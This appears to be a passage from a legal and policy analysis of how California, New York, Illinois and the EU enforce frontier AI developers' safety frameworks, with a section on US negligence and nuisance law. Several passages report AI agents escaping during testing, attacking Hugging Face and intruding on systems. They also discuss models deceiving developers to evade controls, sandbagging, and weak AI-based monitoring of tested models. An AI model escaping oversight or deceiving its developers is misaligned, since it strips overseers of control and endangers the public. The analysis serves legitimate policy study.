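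The Office will probably receive few incident reports, because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone, so only the deception clause might have required OpenAI to report it.

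### Recognised standards as a minimum or a disclosure

The first of SB 53's ten subjects is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. If this requires developers to adopt such standards, California has an external standard that will become stricter as standards bodies develop new ones. Otherwise, developers only have to disclose what they do.

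Two points support the stricter reading. A developer that wrote "we incorporate no standards" would hardly be describing an approach to incorporating them, and the Act requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes.

The rest of the Act supports the weaker reading. The fifth subject, "using third parties" to assess risks, has the same grammar as the first. If the first made standards compulsory, the fifth would make outside assessment compulsory too, yet legislators removed the audit requirement before passing the bill. The Act also names no standards and authorises no one to choose them. It does contain a clause that can make outside rules on incident reporting binding. The Office of Emergency Services may designate federal rules that are at least as strict as California's, and a developer that chooses to follow those rules violates the Act if it breaks them. The Act has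 no similar clause for safety standards.

The clause therefore most likely requires only disclosure, although a standard can still become binding if the developer adopts it. A developer that promises in its framework to follow a particular security standard must then do so, because it must comply with its framework. Companies thus have a legal reason to write instead that their framework is "informed by" the standard, which commits them to very little.

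New York and Illinois copied the subject almost word for word, so the same reasoning applies there.

### New York's lost ban and new office

New York came close to banning some releases outright. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that the developer determined would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage, according to MultiState, which tracks state legislation. The state could have used this ban against a release that complied with a lax framework, though the ban would have been much weaker if the developer's own determination was final.

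An amendment removed the ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk, so descriptions of the 2025 bill are out of date on this point. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaces the whole article that the legislature had passed. The new article is printed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and part of it already appears in the state's code, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

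New York still prohibits large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement only has to identify the company, its offices, its main owners and some people to contact, so this is not a ban on releasing models without a valid framework. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any unpaid fees.

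New York's framework duty differs from California's by a few words. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" each one. New York's attorney general could argue that a threshold like "substantially accelerating" lacks the required detail. This content review would cover only clarity, so a developer could satisfy it with a precise threshold that no model will reach for years.

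New York has also created an office within its Department of Financial Services, funded by charges on the large developers, to administer the Act. The office will review incident reports, receive the summaries of risks from internal use and, from 2028, publish an annual report that can recommend changes to the law. Developers must send their summaries every three months unless the office agrees to a less frequent schedule.

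The office's most important power may be to write regulations implementing the Act. It could define "in detail" to mean that each threshold must include a measurement and the test that produces it. It may also consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks, which would make the frameworks easier to compare. A regulation that set the level of a threshold would be much harder to defend in court, because the Act requires developers only to describe their thresholds. Any lawsuit against a developer for breaking its framework would have to come from the attorney general, not the office.

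### What auditors in Illinois must judge

Advocates wanted compulsory audits in all three states but got them only in Illinois, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law takes effect in January 2027 but the audits start a year later, which gives developers time to build compliance programmes.

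The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on frameworks, explain any material deviation, and recommend improvements to how the developer ensures compliance. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has given senior staff responsibility and enough power to carry it out.

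The audit is mainly a compliance check. The section also contains the list of ten subjects and the ban on false statements, so an auditor would have to notice a missing subject and might have to question a doubtful claim about risk. The Act does not require an opinion on whether the developer's thresholds are low enough or its safeguards strong enough.

A determined auditor can best go further when assessing internal controls. In the example of the doubled research speed, an auditor could report that the committee had no guidance on what "substantially" meant and that nobody outside the release team could overrule the committee. The developer could still pass the audit, but the criticism would be on record.

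Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still picks the auditor, pays it directly and can replace it the following year. The Gujarat experiment suggests these are serious weaknesses.

Auditors can see any material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, though the developer can make them read it on its premises and limit their notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Act entitles the emergency management agency and the attorney general only to a redacted copy. It also exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, so legislators presumably expected officials to obtain one in some cases. Without one, an official who wanted to challenge a threshold might know less about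 it than the auditor the developer had hired.

A developer may comply with the Illinois law by following federal incident reporting rules, but only if those rules come with equivalent outside audits. A developer therefore cannot avoid the audits by choosing a weaker federal scheme, although Congress could still override the state law.

### Anthropic's two documents

Making a company's promises binding gives it a reason to promise less and to keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document. Anthropic now has two documents.

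Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the Act and other regulatory requirements. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has had since 2023, would remain voluntary and reflect what it thought best practice should be, even where this went beyond the law or differed from it.

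This explanation is reasonable, because nobody yet knows which safeguards work best, and a company that risked a penalty for every failed experiment would be reluctant to announce any. A separate voluntary policy lets Anthropic publish an ambitious goal before it is sure of meeting it. Keeping the two documents separate does not by itself show that the binding one is weak.

A critic could reply that separating the compliance framework from the voluntary policy leaves the state unable to enforce the promises that go beyond the legal requirements. Anthropic welcomed SB 53 partly because the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments when competition intensified. That protection is strongest for commitments in the compliance framework. Anthropic can weaken a promise in its voluntary policy without justifying the change to the state, unless the Act covers that policy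 too.

SB 53 might also apply to Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The Act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which fairly describes the policy. An attorney general could argue that a company cannot avoid the Act by giving a document another name. Anthropic could answer that the Act requires one framework and that the company has identified it. The ban on misleading statements applies to both the identified framework and the policy in any case, so Anthropic could not safely claim in the policy to use a safeguard that it had stopped using.

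California's fines are too small to be the main reason for caution. Suppose that a developer considers promising an outside test before every release. It sees a 1 in 10 chance of missing a test during the year, and a 1 in 2 chance that the state would then win the maximum penalty:

0.1 × 0.5 × $1 million = $50,000

Few companies with billions in revenue would give up a useful promise to save $50,000. They probably worry more that a proven violation would damage their reputation or help someone else sue them.

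### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

The first public dispute about SB 53 began in February 2026, just after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI treated the model as High risk in cybersecurity, but said in its safety report that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's reply that the group had misread the framework. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to operate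 independently for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that the company therefore couldn't prove the model lacked this autonomy, especially since an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already ranked first in the world on a measure of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found the wording unambiguous.

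The dispute shows how an unclear rule favours the company that wrote it. OpenAI published its interpretation of its own clause in the safety report released with the model, so nobody outside the company could object before the release. If a court accepted that interpretation, OpenAI would have complied. Even if the court treated it as a material change to the framework, OpenAI might still have complied by publishing and justifying the change within 30 days. Under the British safety test, a developer would have had to prove that the safeguards were not reasonably practicable, whereas in California the attorney general would have to prove that the framework required them.

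Fortune (2026) reported another complaint in July, after the Hugging Face attack. Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought the models involved appeared to meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards before development can continue. OpenAI later classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical, but this does not show whether it should have classed the models in the attack that way.

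The Midas Project's September complaint was easier to check. In May OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal duties. The framework committed the company to assigning each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini found no tiers in the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

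OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it described the newer Frontier Governance Framework as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its Frontier Governance Framework. If it assigned them but kept them private, it may have broken SB 53's separate duty to publish a summary of its assessments and their results. OpenAI's best defence would be that its existing evaluations were equivalent to assigning the tiers, but this would be harder to show for loss of control than for cyberattacks.

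Even if the state proved the whole complaint, the penalty would be modest. The Act does not define how to count violations. At up to $1 million per violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million if each of the three releases counted as one violation, or $12 million if each of the twelve missing tiers did.

The Midas Project cannot sue under SB 53, so it depends on the attorney general to act on its complaints. In February his office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. In November the office sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, accusing the company of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). None of the Midas Project's allegations is known to have led to a penalty under SB 53.

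### The case for gathering evidence first

The Carnegie Endowment defends California's approach as an answer to what it calls an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that a detailed rule may lock in a bad method, but waiting for certainty could leave the public exposed to serious harm. The disclosures that SB 53 requires can supply evidence for better rules later. Carnegie's November report, written to guide officials putting such laws into practice, recommends that California build on SB 53 by strengthening independent evaluation, getting enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that automates AI research.

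The report discloses that one writer has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for California's Office of Emergency Services. These ties give the contributors practical knowledge but make them less independent of the companies and officials whose work the report discusses.

The Midas Project's complaints give the approach some support. The group could notice the missing risk tiers only because the framework was published, and the omission would have been only a broken promise without SB 53. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex also showed that one clause needed clearer wording. The Midas Project, an outside group, found both problems within nine months of the Act taking effect, at no cost to the state.

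Johnston, however, told Nolan that SB 53 requires little, since a developer can adopt whatever plan it likes, change it when necessary and avoid trouble by following it honestly. An analysis for the California Legislature similarly described the approach as "very light-touch" and much narrower than the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Even Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, has since called for governments to have the power to block dangerous releases, as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports.

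The Act also provides little of the verification in "trust but verify." The Office of Emergency Services can read what developers send it, but the Act gives it no right to inspect a company or repeat a test. The attorney general can investigate a suspected breach, but this is not a regular check on every developer. Illinois's audits will provide some routine verification, but developers will not have to hire an auditor until 2028, two years after SB 53 took effect.

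Gathering evidence first also works better for some questions than others. Disclosures can show that a clause is ambiguous or that a company skipped a step, but they are less likely to show that a threshold is too high. The most persuasive evidence of that would be a disaster, and the summaries that might give earlier warning come from the developer. Officials would learn more by comparing how several developers assess the same capability, but none of the three laws requires such a comparison.

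As a modest minimum, legislators could require measurable thresholds now and decide the right level for each once they have more evidence. California's Government Operations Agency seems to think the state can already go further, since it recommended that the state set baseline standards six days after Carnegie published its report.

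## The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce catastrophic risk, whereas the American laws require them to describe how they approach it and then do what they described. The Act doesn't mention safety frameworks, which come from a voluntary code of practice. Most leading developers have signed the code to show that they comply with the Act.

### From Article 55 to a company's framework

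Article 55 applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' wide reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the models.

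The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can designate smaller models too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* concludes that the EU covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any current American state law.

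Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it using state-of-the-art protocols, assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The duty to assess and mitigate risks covers those from developing the model as well as from selling or using it.

Article 56 requires the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, to encourage codes of practice that spell out the duties in detail. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of the current Code, published in July 2025. The chairs and vice-chairs of the group that wrote its safety and security chapter describe it as one way to comply with the duties on systemic risk. The chapter's first commitment requires each signatory to write a safety framework, follow it and keep it up to date.

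### How a signatory decides that a risk is acceptable

A signatory first identifies the systemic risks its model might create. It must always consider four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has the same four categories.

For each of these, the developer defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The framework must describe the safeguards each tier requires and explain why applying the tiers will keep the risk acceptable.

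The developer then tests the model, estimates the risk and compares the result with its criteria. It must leave a safety margin, because the tests may miss some of what the model can do and the safeguards may work less well than expected. Under Commitment 4 of the Code, it uses this comparison to decide whether to go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must add safeguards and assess the risk again, or hold the model back.

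The developer sends the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. The same deadline applies to updates, which need a changelog explaining what changed and why. The developer also sends the Office a Model Report for each model it releases, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

But the developer does not have to wait for a response after filing a change, so it could loosen a risk tier and release a model before regulators in Brussels had read the changelog. It would still have to justify the release in the Model Report, which makes it harder to change the rules quietly than under California's law.

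The Code also requires signatories to review their frameworks at least once a year after releasing a model, and sooner if they have reason to doubt them. The company itself must assess whether its framework is adequate for the risks and whether the company has followed it.

### The words that could make a framework inadequate

The Code requires a framework to be and remain "state-of-the-art". It defines the term as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what developers accept as best practice. A framework that matches every competitor's could therefore fail this requirement.

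Signatories also recognise in the chapter's opening principles that they will often need to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This resembles the British safety test, since the developer would have to justify choosing the weaker method. However, the word "often" is open to dispute, and the sentence appears in the principles rather than in the Code's specific measures.

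The word "measurable" may be more useful to an official, who could use it to reject a tier defined only by "substantially accelerating" research, even without knowing how much acceleration is dangerous.

The Code also calls for "appropriate" tiers, safety margins and safeguards, and sets no level at which a risk becomes unacceptable. An earlier draft came closer to setting outside targets, but according to Lexis+, the March 2025 version removed key performance indicators and asked developers to define their own criteria for acceptable risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice. That fits the steps a developer must take, but the Code sets no comparable minimum for how safe the model must be.

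The developer interprets these words first. The AI Office can disagree, and if the Commission imposes a fine, the developer can challenge it in the EU's courts, which have not yet ruled on what any of the words mean. European standards bodies may later help define the words. Under the Act, a developer that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers.

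Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. The Commission could in principle find that a signatory had taken every step in the Code and still breached Article 55 by accepting too much risk. Such a case would be awkward to bring, because the Commission assessed the Code as adequate in 2025, and the company would reply that it had done what the Commission recommended.

### Developers that did not sign

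Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it can rely on the Code for its Article 55 duties but has to show compliance with the Act's transparency and copyright duties separately.

A developer that does not adhere to the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. For instance, it could design a framework without capability tiers if it could show that its method controlled the risks equally well. The Commission's guidelines suggest that the company compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. They also warn that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information. The Code therefore influences companies that rejected it, because officials will probably judge their measures against it.

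Refusing to sign the Code may still matter for duties that appear only there. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told reporters that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But CSIS points out that the Act does not mandate third-party evaluations. The requirement is in the Code, with exceptions, such as for a model at least as safe as one already assessed. A developer that hasn't signed the Code could argue that tests by its own staff were adequate.

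Signing the Code does not protect a company that does not follow it. A signatory whose framework lacks measurable tiers is not adhering to that part of the Code, and would presumably have to show another adequate way of complying with the Act, as Meta has to.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026.

| Power | Main condition for using it | Use by early December 2026 |
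|---|---|---|
| Request information | Needed to check compliance | Several rounds since late August |
| Evaluate a model | The information is insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk | None announced |
| Request stronger safeguards | An evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk | None announced |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Necessary and appropriate | None announced |
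| Impose urgent interim measures | Risk of serious harm, and a preliminary finding of a breach | None announced |
| Fine the developer | An intentional or negligent breach, or failure to cooperate | None |

Under Article 93, as adopted in 2024, the Commission can request stronger safeguards only after it has evaluated the model and found reason for serious concern about a systemic risk. A defect in the text of a framework is not enough by itself. The Commission could fine a developer under Article 101 without an evaluation if other evidence showed a breach of Article 55. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission must consider any commitments the developer made under the Code.

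The rules on evaluations are stronger than anything in the American state laws. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission can demand access to a model's source code and weights, along with any other access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This should make it harder for the developer to learn which tests the Commission uses and train a model to pass them.

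The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It must consider whether they had a contract with the developer, or another developer, during at least the previous twelve months. These rules avoid much of the pressure an auditor faces when the developer hires and can replace them.

In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. A company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings and can ask to see the file. The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine, although steps in its investigation interrupt that period.

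Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He bases this partly on how enforcement of the EU's data protection law began.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers before the Office, adds that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

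On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than thirty companies to request information, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*. Some requests concerned copyright and training data. Others went to the most advanced developers and covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release.

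The Commission did not name the recipients at first. Virkkunen then identified OpenAI and Anthropic in an interview and mentioned several Chinese firms, according to dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) describes a Euronews report that both American companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the Office judged these insufficient. The Office was judging how much information the companies had provided, not whether their frameworks were good enough.

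On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. An alert from the panel about a systemic risk can lead the Office to evaluate a model.

The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, about the attack on Hugging Face and three intrusions by Anthropic's models. Virkkunen said it sent them on 6 November, but Bloomberg's sources said October. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from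 the press.

The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission is planning formal proceedings against both, perhaps in December but possibly not until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had announced no formal proceedings by early December, although some news reports already refer to an investigation.

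No developer's framework has yet been publicly found inadequate under the Act or the Code.

### Who sets the acceptable level of risk

A signatory chooses how much risk to accept and then judges whether its own model stays within that amount. Uuk reports that several civil society groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, warned EU leaders of a related problem in an open letter in November: the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results, and to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

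Verification would show whether a developer had misreported its tests, but not whether its tiers were too high. Suppose one company holds back any model that can break into a small firm's network without help, while another holds back only models that can shut down a national power grid. Both tiers could be measurable, and both companies could apply a safety margin, test carefully and report honestly.

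The AI Office could argue that the second company's tier was not "appropriate" and that the other company's framework showed what the state of the art allowed. It could also rely on Article 55 directly, since the duty to mitigate systemic risks does not depend on how much risk a company is willing to accept. California's attorney general has no equivalent argument.

This makes the European standard an external limit, at least formally. It is strongest against vague tiers and missing steps, because an official can point to a specific requirement. An official who objects to a tier that is clear but too high has to rely on words that no court has interpreted, and no published decision or guidance gives a level of risk that a framework may not exceed.

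Virkkunen suggested a blunter test in her interview with dpa. She thought that a company that says its system is very dangerous should not put it on the market. Making this a rule would penalise candour, since a developer could avoid it by describing the same model more mildly.

The Office's capacity also affects how far it can use its powers. About 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. They could read a dozen frameworks closely, but testing the models as well would be a much bigger job.

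### Models used only inside the company

The incidents this summer happened while companies were testing models, and the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Lawyers quoted in reports on the case argue that this exclusion puts the tests outside the Commission's authority.

A Commission official read the Act differently, telling journalists that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* expects that this broad interpretation could lead to the first legal fights over the Act. Bloomberg's sources suggested another route, treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

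The difference matters for prevention because, on the official's reading, the Commission could act only after a model had escaped. If the failure was in the risk assessment, the breach came earlier, and officials could look for the same failure at other companies before anything went wrong. Article 55 gives this second reading some support because it covers risks from development. The companies' position also seems weaker for any model already on sale when they tested it, since the exclusion covers only activity before release.

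A separate problem arises when a developer deliberately uses a model inside the company. It might, for example, train a model that doubles the speed of its own research and never sell it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, find several ways the Act could cover such a model. Under the Act, a company can put an AI system into service for its "own use", and the research exemption applies only to systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

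However, the Act defines "own use" as use "in the Union", so a model that only researchers in San Francisco use might fall outside it. The Act's explanatory recitals exclude some models used for purely internal processes, but they also say that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

Signatories have promised more than this, because the Code covers decisions to develop and use a model as well as to release it. But the detailed Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market. Kwon and Casper note that if a model never does, the main document the AI Office has is the company's framework, which describes its processes at a high level. The developer also decides which changes to a model are "material" enough to require a new assessment, which gives it a good deal of discretion when it keeps retraining a model for internal use and has no release date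 to prompt a review.

California at least requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use. In Europe, the Office might not learn about the research model until a serious incident, which signatories must report at any stage of a model's life. It could find out sooner by asking every developer which models its staff use. An employee or contractor could also report the model anonymously through the Office's whistleblower tool. Members of the public have no similar option, because the general complaints tool excludes the duties in Articles 53 to 55.

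Even if the Office learned that the model was dangerous, taking it off the European market would not stop the developer from using it in California. The Commission would have to rely on fining the developer or requesting stronger safeguards, and the developer could contest either measure by arguing that the Act did not apply.

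## Using general law: consumer protection, public nuisance and negligence

The EU's AI Act may not cover a model that a developer is only testing, but American laws on deception, public nuisance and negligence have no such exception. Although these laws don't mention AI, a court can use their general standards to judge a developer's safety rules, much as English judges used the common law to judge guild by-laws. In 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, advised businesses that develop AI about their duties under existing state law, according to the California Department of Justice. In November 2026 he sued OpenAI under laws of this kind.

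| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Who usually sues |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | A statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable people about something that affects their choices | A federal agency or a state's attorney general |
| Unfair practice (federal test) | Likely substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh | The same |
| Public nuisance | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares | An attorney general, city or county |
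| Negligence | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and harm that the failure caused | The injured person or business |

### Misleading statements and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. It can prove deception without showing that a company meant to mislead anyone or that a customer lost money.

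Suppose a developer advertises that its staff watch every test of its models around the clock, but nobody watches at weekends. A bank that bought the model partly because of this claim has a good complaint. A student who uses the model for homework probably never cared about the claim, so the developer could argue that it did not affect most customers' choices. Deception law also mainly checks whether a company did what it said, rather than whether its safety rules are good enough, because the company's own words set the standard.

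The ban on unfair practices doesn't depend on what a company promised. The FTC used it against the hotel group Wyndham after hackers broke into the company's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole data on more than 619,000 customers. Wyndham objected that no rule had told hotels what security they needed. In *FTC v Wyndham Worldwide* (2015) a federal appeals court let the case proceed, holding that the statute itself gave fair warning that a company must weigh the likely harm to consumers against the cost of better security. Wyndham's position was especially weak because the third attack followed two others.

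A general standard may be enough for the FTC to condemn a developer's safety rules, but the FTC would then have the harder task of specifying what must replace them. It ordered LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme after a file on about 9,300 patients became available on a file-sharing network. An appeals court threw out the order in 2018 because it did not require the company to do, or stop doing, anything specific. An order telling an AI developer to maintain "adequate safeguards" would be open to the same challenge.

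The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can seek fines if the company later breaks an order. Facebook accepted a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had broken that order.

In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, writes that the inquiry followed the attack on Hugging Face, though Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Because the inquiry covers several companies, the FTC could compare what each company tells customers with the results of that company's own tests. Myrow warns that such investigations can take years.

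### Unfair practices and public nuisance in California

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public. The meaning of "unfair" is less settled, but under one test courts weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness. Because the law also covers "unlawful" practices, the state may be able to sue under it when a company breaks another statute.

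Public nuisance is an older idea that covers things like blocking a highway or polluting a river. A California court asks whether the interference affects a community or a considerable number of people, and whether the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct. This can amount to content review of a company's own rules, because a factory that follows its waste rules perfectly is still a nuisance if those rules let it poison the river.

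Courts disagree about how far public nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeals court held that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court took a narrower view. It overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioid painkillers because it did not think nuisance law covered making and selling lawful products. An AI developer would prefer the Oklahoma approach, but that reasoning applies less well to a dangerous experiment than to a product.

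### Tugboats without radios

A company accused of negligence often replies that everyone else in its industry does the same.

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges north from Virginia when a gale blew up off New Jersey. Two barges sank with their cargo. The government broadcast weather forecasts by radio twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter in Delaware Bay, partly because their captains had heard that bad weather was coming. The owner of the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper* had not supplied radios, and the captains' own sets did not work.

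In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held two tugs without working radios unseaworthy, even though he found that only one towing line equipped its tugs with radios. A suitable radio was cheap, reasonably reliable if maintained, and obviously useful. Hand accepted that common practice usually shows what is prudent, but thought a whole trade might have "unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He wrote that a trade "never may set its own tests" and that courts have the last word.

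Lawyers cite the case for negligence in general, though strictly it was about whether ships were fit for sea. It is also a less dramatic precedent than its reputation suggests, because there may have been no lax custom for Hand to reject. The trial judge, who reached the same result, had found that coastal tugs used radios almost universally.

*Helling v Carey* (1974) is a clearer example. Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, because only about 1 in 25,000 people that young had it. Barbara Helling had lost much of her sight to the disease by the age of 32. The Washington Supreme Court held her doctors negligent even though they had followed their profession's standard practice, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless. Few courts have gone as far in medical cases, where they usually let the profession define reasonable care.

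Industry practice is still useful evidence for either side. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that groups such as METR have told Congress that many frontier developers mainly use other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or restrain the models with written prompts. If a test monitored in this way caused harm, the developer could argue that its competitors do the same. The claimant would answer that a stronger precaution was available at modest cost, such as running the test on computers with no internet connection. A developer that had done less than its competitors would find it much harder to defend itself.

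Hand later expressed the comparison as a formula. In *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), he suggested that failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose a precaution would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 million loss:

0.001 × $100 million = $100,000

A company would be negligent if it refused to spend $90,000 on this precaution, but not $150,000. Under the British test of reasonable practicability, with a disproportion factor of 10, it would have to spend up to about $1 million. Judges and juries rarely do this arithmetic, and for AI they would face the same disputes about P as a regulator.

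Negligence law also requires harm, and some kinds of harm do not count. A gas leak near Los Angeles that began in 2015 drove customers away from local businesses for about four months. The California Supreme Court held in 2019 that the businesses could not recover their lost income in negligence, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. Companies that lost business because an AI agent shut down someone else's network might face the same obstacle.

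A developer that complies with every duty in a statute such as SB 53 could still be negligent if a careful developer would have done more.

### When a company breaks its own manual

American courts generally agree that breaking an internal rule is not negligence in itself. They differ on how far it counts as evidence.

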